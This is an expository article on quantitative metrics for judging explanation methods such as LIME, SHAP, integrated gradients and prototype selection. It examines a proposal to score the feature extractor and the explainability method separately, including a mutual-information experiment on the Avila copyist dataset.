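# Scoring and Comparing Explanation Methods: Quantitative Metrics and the Split Between Feature Extractor and Explainability Method

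## Explanation methods and what there is to measure

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model, one input and the model's output for that input, and returns something a person can read as the reason for the output. The model may label photographs, score loan applications or sort news stories by topic. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) traces the idea to a program that helped doctors make diagnoses. It became a recognised field only after 2010, as deep learning produced accurate models that nobody could follow by reading their weights.

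There are now many explanation methods, and two of them can give different explanations of the same output. Vilone and Longo found that researchers were still struggling to agree on objective criteria for validating explanations. One response is to score explanations numerically. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) proposes a set of such scores and argues that the features an explanation uses and the statement it makes about them need separate scores.

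*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats the trained model as a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ and returns a single number $f(x)$. For a photograph, the $x_i$ are pixel intensities, and $f(x)$ might be the amount of evidence for the class "wolf". Training is over, so $f$ is fixed, and an explanation describes $f$, not the world. If a hospital's model has learned to predict illness from patient ID numbers because the two happened to correlate in the training records, a correct explanation attributes the prediction to the ID number, even though this makes no medical sense.

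Most of the scoring literature deals with feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its importance to one output. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, for example, the attribution might give "sneeze" and "headache" positive weights and "no fatigue" a negative one. An example-based explanation shows other inputs, such as six handwritten digits typical of those a classifier labels as 4, or a similar digit that it labels differently. Concept-based explanations refer to directions in the network's internal activations that correspond to concepts people have words for, such as a colour, a material or an object part. A user might learn that the score for "zebra" rises as the activations move in the direction for "striped".

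### How the main methods work

The simplest attribution is the plain gradient, or saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. Near a given image, a deep network behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. One backward pass computes these derivatives, and the map displays their absolute values. A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot.

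Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero. A feature therefore needs both a large derivative and a sizeable value to get a high score.

Both methods look at the slope in one place, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network that rises steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so saliency and input times gradient both assign $x$ no importance, although the output depends on nothing else. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of the features (a black image, for instance) and adds up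 the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable case with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole rise in the output. The attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The method requires between 20 and 300 calls to the network, and the user has to justify the choice of baseline.

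LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it needs no gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) applies it to image classifiers by dividing an image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. LIME greys out random subsets of the patches, runs the model on each altered image, and fits a small linear model that predicts the output from which patches remain visible. The fit gives more weight to altered images closer to the original, and a cap on the number of patches keeps the explanation short. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) points out that the number of patches depends on the segmentation algorithm as well as the image, so changing the algorithm changes what the explanation can refer to. Ribeiro and colleagues also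 mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of patches cannot explain.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among cooperating players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Features are added one at a time, and a feature's share is the change in output when it is added, averaged over every possible order. According to *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019), the shares sum to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, so practical versions sample a few combinations and estimate the rest.

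Class activation maps work only for convolutional networks whose final layers follow a particular design. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) describes a network whose last convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, each showing how strongly the layer responds to some visual pattern at each place in the image. The network averages each grid to one number and computes the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Summing the original grids with the same weights gives a coarse heat map of how much each place contributed to the class score.

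Prototype selection picks a few real inputs to represent many. The k-medoids algorithm clusters the data and returns an actual data point as the centre of each cluster. As *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes it, MMD-critic starts from an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever point most reduces the mismatch between the list and the whole dataset. It also returns "criticisms", which *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) defines as instances that the prototypes represent poorly. A variant, ProtoDash, weights each prototype by importance. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) classes MMD-critic as a "before the model" method, since it analyses only the dataset. One has to run $f$ on the prototypes to find out whether they are also typical for $f$.

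### No known correct explanation

Scoring a classifier means comparing its labels with the correct ones, but correct explanations are usually unavailable. Samek and colleagues think it is generally impossible to collect them, because an expert would already have to understand how the network decides, which is what the explanation method was meant to show. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) compares this to judging a clustering without labels, where only internal criteria remain, and proposes building benchmarks with planted answers instead.

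One partial solution is to test an explanation method on models whose important features are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any input, read the important features directly from the models, and found that LIME recovered over 90 per cent of them. But a person could have read these models without LIME, and success on them is only indirect evidence about deep networks.

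I would be too simple, though, to put all the difficulty down to the opacity of networks.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the function is fully understood but the right attribution is still open. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is smaller all along the path. The Shapley rule assigns half to each feature, because changing either one from its baseline to its input value has no effect if done first and raises the output by 1 if done second. Both attributions sum to the total rise. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either, and it is hard to see what further fact about $f$ could decide between them.

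Human judgement is a poor substitute for ground truth, because people tend to judge an explanation by how they would do the task themselves. One common test is to draw a box around the object in a photograph and measure how much of the attribution falls inside it. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a network may also use context. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlights the leaf.

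Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Of these students, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. If a faulty method had highlighted the animal's muzzle instead, the explanation would have been false but would have matched how a person tells a wolf from a husky. The experiment did not test false explanations, so it does not show how often people accept them, but it does suggest how readily people revise their trust after seeing a few highlighted patches.

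### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the ways of evaluating explanations by how much of the real situation they keep, and their terms are still used.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without explanations, and the researcher counts their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also set a demanding baseline, the help that an explanation written by another human would have given. Application-grounded evidence is the most direct but also the rarest. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, reports that researchers in that field seldom attempt such evaluations because they are slow and the results apply to only one application.

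Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output, or say how the input would have to change for the output to change. Choosing between explanations rewards plausibility, so a persuasive but false explanation can score well. Predicting the output guards against this better because the volunteer's answer is checked against what the model actually does.

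Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal definition as a proxy for explanation quality, so a computer can calculate the score without human subjects. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy, but they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. They leave open which proxies are valid for which applications. To investigate this, they suggest measuring how each method performs on many real tasks, recording the results in a large table, and looking for factors that explain the pattern, though they concede that filling each cell would be expensive.

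Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez place their scores at this level. The scores are meant to make user studies cheaper, without replacing them, by picking out a small set of explanations worth showing to participants. This reverses the order that Doshi-Velez and Kim prefer, since the calculation comes before the human test. If a score is a bad stand-in for that test, researchers will discard good explanations before any participant has seen them, and the study that follows cannot reveal the loss.

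### Four qualities, and a conflict

The computed scores mostly target four qualities.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues require it only near the input being explained, because a fully faithful explanation would have to be the complete model. Even this local faithfulness can mean several things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that existing measures can give conflicting results on whether the same explanation is faithful, and traces the conflict to three choices: how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons to use to test that claim, and how to combine the results.

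The simplicity of an explanation is how little a person has to take in. Typical measures are the number of features with a non-zero attribution and the number of examples shown.

Breadth is how many other cases the same explanation covers. "Applications with income under this threshold fail" is broader than an explanation that cites one applicant's exact salary. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez take simplicity and breadth from work by psychologists and philosophers on what people value in explanations. Those researchers set faithfulness aside because they assume the explanations are true. Machine learning researchers cannot assume this, since many of their explanations are approximations.

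Stability is how little an explanation changes when something unimportant changes. Samek and colleagues fed an image network consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient fluctuated much faster than the score for "barbell" did. A saliency map based on that gradient is therefore unstable, even though it gives the local slope of $f$ correctly. Smoothing the map makes it more stable but less accurate about the slope at that point.

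A small experiment by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez shows a conflict between faithfulness and breadth. They used three methods to choose six prototypes per digit for a network that reads rotated handwritten digits with 92 per cent accuracy. They measured faithfulness by how far the network's outputs on the prototypes were from the intended digit (lower is better), and breadth by how much the prototypes differed from one another (higher is better). K-medoids scored best on faithfulness (0.04) and worst on breadth (8.81), ProtoDash did the reverse (0.70 and 11.01), and MMD-critic fell between them on both.

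The prototype images illustrate the trade-off. Someone looking at the k-medoids prototypes for the digit 4 might conclude that the network looks for an open top and a thin stroke, but the examples MMD-critic selected include a 4 with a closed top. ProtoDash scored poorly on faithfulness, but its prototypes were still useful because they suggested that the network may confuse 7 with 2, which someone trying to fix the network would want to know.

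## Splitting an explanation into a feature extractor and an explainability method

K-medoids, MMD-critic and ProtoDash all return images of digits, so their scores can sensibly share a column. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez doubt that explanation methods in general can be compared this way. They start from the idea that how good an explanation seems depends on who gives it, who receives it and what kind of information the receiver wants. They credit this idea to Tim Miller, who has written about social science research on explanation.

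No formula takes the receiver's background as an input. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez instead identify two parts of the explanation itself that reflect context. These are the set of features it refers to and its "modality", their term for the form of its claim, such as attribution or examples.

To explain why a model labelled a photograph as it did, LIME scores superpixels, a saliency map scores individual pixels, and MMD-critic shows other photographs without scores. One way to measure the simplicity of an explanation is to count the features with a non-zero attribution. If LIME divides the photograph into 11 superpixels, its count is at most 11, while the saliency map's may be tens of thousands. Most of that gap comes from the choice of units, and it would remain even if LIME calculated its scores very badly. MMD-critic has no attributions to count. Its example photographs could be counted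 instead, but six photographs and 11 superpixels do not seem comparable.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez divide the explanation pipeline into a feature extractor and an explainability method. The feature extractor is a function $g$ that turns the raw input $X$ into features $Z = g(X)$, and they score it by how much information it keeps. The explainability method produces a claim about those features, and its metrics depend on whether it gives attributions or examples. They compare the extractor to an alphabet and the method to a grammar. "Vocabulary" might have been closer than "alphabet", because the choice of features limits what an explanation can mention, whereas an alphabet can spell any word.

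They acknowledge that earlier researchers had already seen how much the extractor matters in designing an explanation method, but they claim that using the division to evaluate one is new. This division does not capture everything Miller meant by context, though. A radiologist and a patient could understand very different amounts from the same heat map over the same patches, even though the extractor and the explainability method would be the same for both.

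### Four qualities from philosophy

For what the two sets of metrics should measure, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez take the criteria of simplicity and breadth from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. They take a finer breakdown from the philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski, who proposed dimensions for assessing simplicity and breadth objectively.

A model might predict heart disease for a patient with a blood pressure of 163. One explanation cites the exact figure, and another cites "blood pressure above 140". The second has more *non-sensitivity*, meaning robustness to unimportant details, because it would still hold at a reading of 161. It also has a higher *degree of integration*, meaning that it applies to more cases, and probably more *cognitive salience*, which is how easily a person grasps it. The first has more *factual accuracy*, which here means detail. The name is a little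 misleading, because both explanations could be true of the model.

Here a change of units moved all four qualities, with no change to the method that assigns the importance. But a change of method can move them too. If the explanation keeps exact values and reports only the three largest attributions, it becomes easier to grasp and less detailed. One therefore cannot hand simplicity to the extractor and faithfulness to the method, and Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez do not try to: they monitor simplicity, breadth and faithfulness on both sides of the division. (They also reuse the name "non-sensitivity" for one of their metrics, which checks whether the features with zero attribution are the ones the model ignores. That is a different thing from robustness to small details.)

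### LIME, one step at a time

In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) run LIME on a photograph of a dog that the image classifier Inception v3 labels "Eskimo dog" with 83 per cent probability.

1. Segment: an algorithm divides the photograph into 11 superpixels. From here on LIME represents the photograph as a list of eleven 1s, where 1 means that a patch is intact and 0 means that it is hidden.
2. Sample: LIME draws many random lists of 0s and 1s.
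3. Occlude: it turns each list back into a picture by filling every hidden patch with that patch's average colour.
4. Query: it runs the classifier on each altered picture and records the probability of "Eskimo dog".
5. Fit: it trains the weighted linear model to predict this probability from the list.

The closeness weight in the last step depends on the share of patches still visible. With $m$ of the 11 visible, Sokol and Flach's settings amount to

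$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1-\sqrt{m/11}}{0.25}\right)^2\right)$$

which gives about 0.98 for ten visible patches, 0.58 for six and 0.02 for one. The most important patch ends up with a coefficient of 0.409 and the next with 0.326.

Segmenting clearly belongs to the feature extractor, since it determines what the explanation can refer to. Fitting belongs to the explainability method. Querying only runs the model, so it hardly matters where it goes, although someone still has to decide which output to record. The two steps in between are harder to assign.

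Sokol and Flach repeated the run with hidden patches painted black, keeping the same segments, random lists and kind of linear model. The top patch's weight fell from 0.409 to 0.299 and the second's rose from 0.326 to 0.332, which reversed their order, although the units and the form of the claim were unchanged. The effect on the classifier was larger. With only the top patch visible, it gave "Eskimo dog" 77 per cent when average colours filled the rest of the picture and 9 per cent when the rest was black. In the black version it preferred "Siberian husky", at 59 per cent. Sokol and Flach point out that average colours often preserve the edges of objects, so a classifier may recognise a dog that LIME has supposedly hidden. A patch of snow also still looks like snow when filled with its average colour, which is off-white.

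There are equally good arguments for putting occlusion in the extractor and in the method. It could belong in the extractor because a 0 in the list has no meaning until someone decides what a hidden patch looks like, and segmentation alone turns any photograph into a row of 1s. LIME also has to map features back to pixels, while the definition $Z = g(X)$ only maps pixels to features. Occlusion could instead belong in the method because the fill colour determines what the attribution compares each patch with. Comparing a patch with a black area supports a different claim from comparing it with its own average colour.

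Sampling is just as hard to assign to the extractor or the method. It doesn't define the units or change the form of the claim, but the coefficients depend on which lists LIME happens to draw. If sampling counts as part of the method, then changing the extractor also affects the method, because the number of possible lists depends on the number of patches. With 11 patches there are only 2,048 lists, few enough for a computer to run in full, and a sample of a thousand covers them fairly well. With 50 patches there are more than $10^{15}$, and a sample of the same size covers almost none of them.

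### Two other ways to cut

*bLIMEy* ("build LIME yourself"; Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) had already divided LIME into three modules so that users could assemble their own surrogate explainers. Surrogate explainers such as LIME train a simple model to imitate a complicated one. The first module, the interpretable representation, converts the input into units a person can understand and, where necessary, back again. The second, data sampling, produces variations on the input and runs the complicated model on them. The third, explanation generation, fits the simple model and reads the explanation from it.

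In this scheme, sampling is a separate module, and the fill colour belongs to the representation because it is part of mapping the representation back to an image. The boundary between the two is not entirely clear, though. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022) adopted the same three modules and kept superpixels throughout. It tried blurring the hidden patches, adding noise to them or changing their contrast, and described this as a change to the sampling.

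Sokol and colleagues use a small tabular example to show what the representation contributes to an explanation. A model takes two numbers, and the input to explain is $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 2$. LIME sorts the first number into three ranges (below 2, from 2 to 7, above 7) and the second into two (below 0, and 0 or more). For each sampled point, it then records whether each number falls in the same range as the input's. The coefficient for $x_1$ therefore indicates whether lying between 2 and 7 raises or lowers the model's output, compared with lying outside that range. If LIME used the raw numbers, the coefficient would instead be a slope, which estimates how much the output changes per unit increase in $x_1$.

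The same example shows how one module constrains another. LIME samples ranges first and must then turn each range back into a number before it can query the model. A range such as "between 2 and 7" contains many numbers, so LIME draws one at random, which is partly why its explanation can vary from run to run. With tabular data, a designer can avoid this problem by sampling numbers first and then sorting them into ranges, but the sampler must then keep the samples close to the input by itself. This order does not work for images, because sampling individual pixels at random would be meaningless.

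*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) splits explanation methods differently, specifying each one by three choices. It covers 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, that measure a feature's influence by removing it.

The first choice is how to remove features. Let $D$ be the set of all features, $S$ the ones that stay, and $\bar{S} = D \setminus S$ the ones removed. One option is to set the removed features to baseline values $r$, so the model's output with only $S$ present becomes $F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar{S}})$. Another is to average the output over plausible values of the removed features.

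The second choice is which behaviour of the model to explain. Let $u(S)$ be the quantity of interest when only $S$ is present. This quantity can be the prediction itself, $u(S) = F(x_S)$, the model's error on this input, or its error over a whole dataset.

Since $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, nobody wants to read $u(S)$ for all of them, and the third choice is how to summarise it. The cheapest summary removes one feature at a time, giving $a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$. SHAP averages over all orders of adding the features. LIME looks for the numbers $b_0, \ldots, b_d$ that minimise

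$$\sum_{S \subseteq D} \pi(S)\Big(u(S) - b_0 - \sum_{i \in S} b_i\Big)^2$$

plus a penalty that favours short explanations. Here $\pi(S)$ is the closeness weight, and $b_1, \ldots, b_d$ are the attributions. LIME's random sampling is then only a way to approximate this sum without visiting every subset.

The table compares LIME's steps with the three schemes. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez do not describe LIME in this detail, so the second column applies their definitions to LIME.

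| Step in LIME | Extractor and method | bLIMEy's modules | Removal framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment the image | Feature extractor | Interpretable representation | Taken as given |
| Sample on/off lists | Unclear | Data sampling | Approximation of the summary |
| Fill hidden patches | Unclear | Interpretable representation (the way back) | Feature removal |
| Query the model | Explainability method | Data sampling | Model behaviour |
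| Fit the linear model | Explainability method | Explanation generation | Summary technique |

The removal framework takes the list of features as given. Covert and colleagues note that some methods can work on superpixels as well as single pixels, but this is not one of their three choices. Their framework mostly divides the explainability method more finely, and it includes occlusion. It does not cover plain gradients or prototypes, because these don't remove features. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's division is coarser but covers occlusion, gradients and prototypes.

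The feature extractor also affects how the explainability method removes features. For tabular data, LIME removes a number by drawing a replacement from one of the other ranges, so the extractor's choice of ranges determines which replacements are possible. Covert and colleagues conclude that this does not fully remove the feature, because the replacement still depends on the original value.

### Why whole pipelines make poor comparisons

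Suppose SHAP gets a better faithfulness score than LIME on a set of photographs. In Covert and colleagues' terms, both methods explain the same behaviour, the prediction, but they differ in how they remove features and how they summarise the results. SHAP may have scored better because it replaced the removed features more realistically or because it summarised the results better. If SHAP also worked on pixels and LIME on superpixels, that difference could explain the result too. The score is a single number for the whole pipeline, so we can't tell from it which part to keep.

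Comparing two finished tools as wholes may be enough for a user who must choose between them. But someone who wants to improve a tool, or to know whether the result will hold for another kind of data, needs a comparison in which only one part differs. Covert and colleagues list many pairs of existing methods that allow this. For example, Occlusion and Prediction Difference Analysis both remove one feature (or one group) at a time and look at how the prediction changes. Occlusion replaces what was removed with zeros, while Prediction Difference Analysis uses values that suit the surrounding pixels, so a difference in their scores reflects the choice of replacement. Where no such pair exists, researchers can build one by recombining the choices made in existing methods, which is how Covert and colleagues produced more than 60 new methods.

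A dispute about LIME shows how easily methods being compared can differ in a second way. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, proposed a new way of sampling for local surrogates. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) contrasts it with LIME's, which it describes as drawing points from a normal distribution centred on the input. The new sampler first finds the nearest point that the model puts in the opposite class, then draws points uniformly from a ball near that point so that the sample covers the local decision boundary.

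Sokol and colleagues object that Laugel and colleagues ran LIME with discretisation (sorting numbers into ranges) switched off. This removed LIME's interpretable representation and much of what keeps a LIME explanation local, leaving the distance weighting and a normal distribution whose spread comes from the entire dataset. Sokol and colleagues argue that the two methods were no longer comparable and that the improvement does not carry over to more general cases. The normal distribution in the 2021 description also fits LIME with discretisation off better than the default.

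The objection seems right about LIME but perhaps too harsh on the experiment. If the new sampler also worked on raw numbers, as its description suggests, then switching off discretisation gave both samplers the same features, which a fair comparison requires. Such a test could show that one sampler beats the other on raw numbers, but not that the winner beats LIME as people normally use it. The experiment did not test whether the advantage would remain with discretisation back on.

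### Two readings of "orthogonal"

In their 2020 proposal, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez write that the feature extractor and the explainability method play "orthogonal roles" in the quality of an explanation, by which they mean that one can easily change the quality by modifying either part independently.

On a weak reading, this means only that each part can be replaced separately. One can keep the superpixels and replace the linear model, or keep the linear model and change the segmentation. Covert and colleagues call their three choices independent in this sense, since they add that any combination is possible.

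The weak reading is mostly true. Sokol and colleagues call their modules independent but warn that each choice may limit what the other modules can do. Some exceptions are not just software limitations. The gradient with respect to "blood pressure above 140" does not exist in the ordinary sense, because the feature jumps from 0 to 1. Prototype selection needs a way to compare inputs, and LIME's superpixels do not provide one, because patch 3 in one photograph does not correspond to patch 3 in the next.

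On a strong reading, the effects of the two parts on quality do not interact. If $Q(e, m)$ is the score of a pipeline with extractor $e$ and method $m$, the strong reading requires

$$Q(e, m) = \alpha(e) + \beta(m)$$

so that each part makes a fixed contribution whatever the other part is. To take invented numbers, suppose method A scores 0.6 on pixels and method B scores 0.4. If superpixels raise A to 0.8, they must raise B to 0.6. If B rose to 0.9 instead, the better method would depend on the features, and "which method is better?" would have no answer until someone fixed the extractor.

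The remark about modifying either part supports only the weak reading. But Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also write in their abstract that performance can be "orthogonally imputed" to the two parts, which requires something closer to the strong reading. Crediting each part with its share of the quality assumes that the shares do not depend on each other. A milder condition is enough for choosing a method, namely that the methods rank in the same order under every extractor, even if the gaps between them change.

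Testing whether either condition holds requires experiments that vary one part at a time, but the dog photograph already gives a reason for doubt. With average-colour filling, the probability of "Eskimo dog" was 77 per cent when only the top patch was visible. According to LIME's coefficients, revealing the second patch as well should have added about 33 percentage points, taking the probability past 100 per cent, but it added only 4. The two patches lie side by side, so they probably carry much of the same evidence, and a linear model cannot represent that overlap. Sokol and Flach think fixing this is impractical without replacing either the representation or the linear model. A segmentation that joined the two patches would remove this overlap, and a surrogate that allows for interactions, such as the regression trees they propose, might do so too. The error comes from using these patches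 with this model, so there is no obvious way to determine how much of it is due to the extractor and how much to the method.

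## Scoring the feature extractor by the information it keeps

If the feature extractor is to have a score of its own, that score cannot depend on which explainability method comes next. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For discrete variables it is

$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)} = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

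The entropy $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ before seeing $Z$, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits if the logarithms are base 2, or in nats if they are natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Each extractor $Z = g(X)$ gets two mutual information scores. The first, $I(X;Z)$, is between the raw input and the features, and it tracks simplicity and breadth. A low value means the extractor discards detail, so different inputs get the same description and one explanation covers more of them. The second, $I(Z;Y)$, is between the features and a target $Y$, such as the class label. It tracks faithfulness and should stay high.

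The two scores constrain each other through the data processing inequality, which states that computing something from $X$ cannot add information about $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

The raw input therefore sets a ceiling on the second score. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, use a related bound, $I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Z)$, so features cannot hold more information about the target than about the input. An extractor that simplifies far enough must lose information about $Y$. The information bottleneck, which predates the scoring proposal, seeks the best trade-off by maximising $I(Z;Y)$ under a cap on $I(X;Z)$.

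Suppose $X$ is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so $H(X)$ is 2 bits, and the model's output $Y$ is "yes" when $X$ is at most 2 and "no" otherwise. One extractor merges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. It keeps 1 bit about $X$ and the full 1 bit about $Y$, because both values in each pair give the same output. A second extractor merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. It also keeps 1 bit about $X$ but nothing about $Y$, because each pair contains one "yes" and one "no". The extractors are equally simple, and $I(Z;Y)$ is correctly higher for the first.

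### Copyist 7

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried the scores on the Avila dataset, which has ten normalised measurements of the writing patterns of 12 copyists who worked on a twelfth-century Bible. They trained a decision tree to identify the copyist and limited it to five levels so that they could read its rules. The tree classified 60.38 per cent of the test samples correctly. They then used LIME to explain one sample that the tree had wrongly assigned to copyist 7.

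The tree answers "7" if a sample satisfies either of these rules:

- intercolumnar distance above −0.10, upper margin above −0.03, lower margin above 0.17, exploitation at most 0.05, and row number at most 0.84;
- intercolumnar distance above −0.10, exploitation between 0.05 and 0.73, row number below 0.84, and peak number above 1.11.

This sample satisfies the second rule, with values of 0.20, 0.41, −0.99 and 2.09 on the four features. It fails the first rule because its upper margin is too small and its exploitation is too high.

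LIME produced an explanation with each of three extractors. "Identity" leaves the measurements unchanged. "Random" replaces three randomly chosen measurements with −10, far outside their normal range. "Entropy", a discretiser supplied with LIME, fits a small decision tree to each measurement separately and uses the split points to divide its values into ranges. The scores are averages over 50 runs, and the last row gives LIME's own measure of fit.

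| Score | Identity | Random | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(X;Z)$ | 8.80 | 3.70 | 0.92 |
| $I(Z;Y)$ | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| LIME's $R^2$ | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

With Identity, LIME ranked the six features that appear in the two rules highest and correctly showed which counted for and against "7". Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez treat this as a success, which is slightly generous, since LIME ranked the lower margin third and the rule that this sample satisfied doesn't mention margins.

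Random happened to overwrite the intercolumnar distance, which both rules test. LIME ranked that feature fourth and dropped the upper margin to ninth. More seriously, the direction of the evidence no longer agreed with the rules.

With Entropy, the six rule features again took the top six places, but in a different order. The range for exploitation, 0.33 to 0.71, fits inside the second rule's limits. The first rule's threshold of −0.03 falls inside the range for the upper margin, −0.46 to 0.08, so the explanation cannot distinguish values on either side of the threshold within that range. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes this as a general drawback of combining discretised features with a linear model, since the explanation loses the exact position of the explained model's decision boundary.

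The worst explanation had the highest $R^2$, the share of the variation in the tree's probability of "7" that LIME's linear model reproduces. $R^2$ measures how well the linear model fits the tree, so it can be high even when the features no longer describe the sample. LIME may have been approximating the tree around a record with an absurd intercolumnar distance, where the tree could well be easier to approximate, but Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez do not test this. They conclude only that nobody should rely completely on such scores. A low score can also mislead, since with Identity the linear model reproduced just 13 per cent of the variation and still found the right features.

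### Where the scores and the explanations disagree

Entropy scored below Random on both information measures but gave the better explanation. Its lower $I(X;Z)$ is consistent with this result, because a lower value is supposed to indicate a simpler and broader explanation, and the discretised explanation was both. The lower $I(Z;Y)$ is a problem because it is the faithfulness score, and Entropy scored 0.41 while Random scored 0.51. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez concede that the values may not correlate with the accuracy of the explanation.

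Some of this mismatch arises because mutual information is an average over the whole dataset, while LIME was explaining a single sample, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez call an exception. If Random chooses three new features for every sample, it includes the intercolumnar distance only three times in ten. An extractor can therefore score reasonably well on average and still lead to a poor explanation of a particular sample.

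But the averages themselves contain errors. Identity leaves $X$ unchanged, so its $I(Z;Y)$ equals $I(X;Y)$, the maximum that the data processing inequality allows for any extractor. Yet Random's average is 0.51, and Identity's is 0.49. The inequality also covers extractors that act at random, as long as the randomness is unrelated to $Y$, so it applies to Random. The errors in the two averages must therefore add up to at least about 0.02, and they could be much larger.

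In this experiment $Y$ is the tree's own prediction, which $X$ determines completely, so the ceiling, $I(X;Y)$, equals the entropy of the predictions. Anyone with the tree can find that by counting how often it gives each answer, without a sophisticated estimate. If the estimate of 0.49 is right and is in nats, the most common answer must account for at least $e^{-0.49}$, or 61 per cent, of the samples, which would be an easy check on the estimator.

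### Why 8.80 is not the information in the measurements

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe the 8.80 for Identity as the entropy of the original features. For continuous measurements, though, the true value is infinite, because an exact copy of a real number preserves infinitely many decimal places.

Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that the mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is also infinite for almost every choice of weights when the network uses a common smooth activation function such as tanh. They warn that an estimate made from data in this case "reveals more about the estimator and the dataset" than about the true value.

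The estimator in the Avila experiment shows how a finite number can come out anyway. It is the method of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*. For each of $N$ records, the method finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, comparing records on $X$ and $Z$ together. It then counts how many records lie closer than that on $X$ alone ($n_x$) and on $Z$ alone ($n_z$). When the two variables are closely related, neighbours on one are neighbours on the other, and the counts stay small. The estimate is

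$$\hat I(X;Z) = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_x + 1) + \psi(n_z + 1) \big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the records and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

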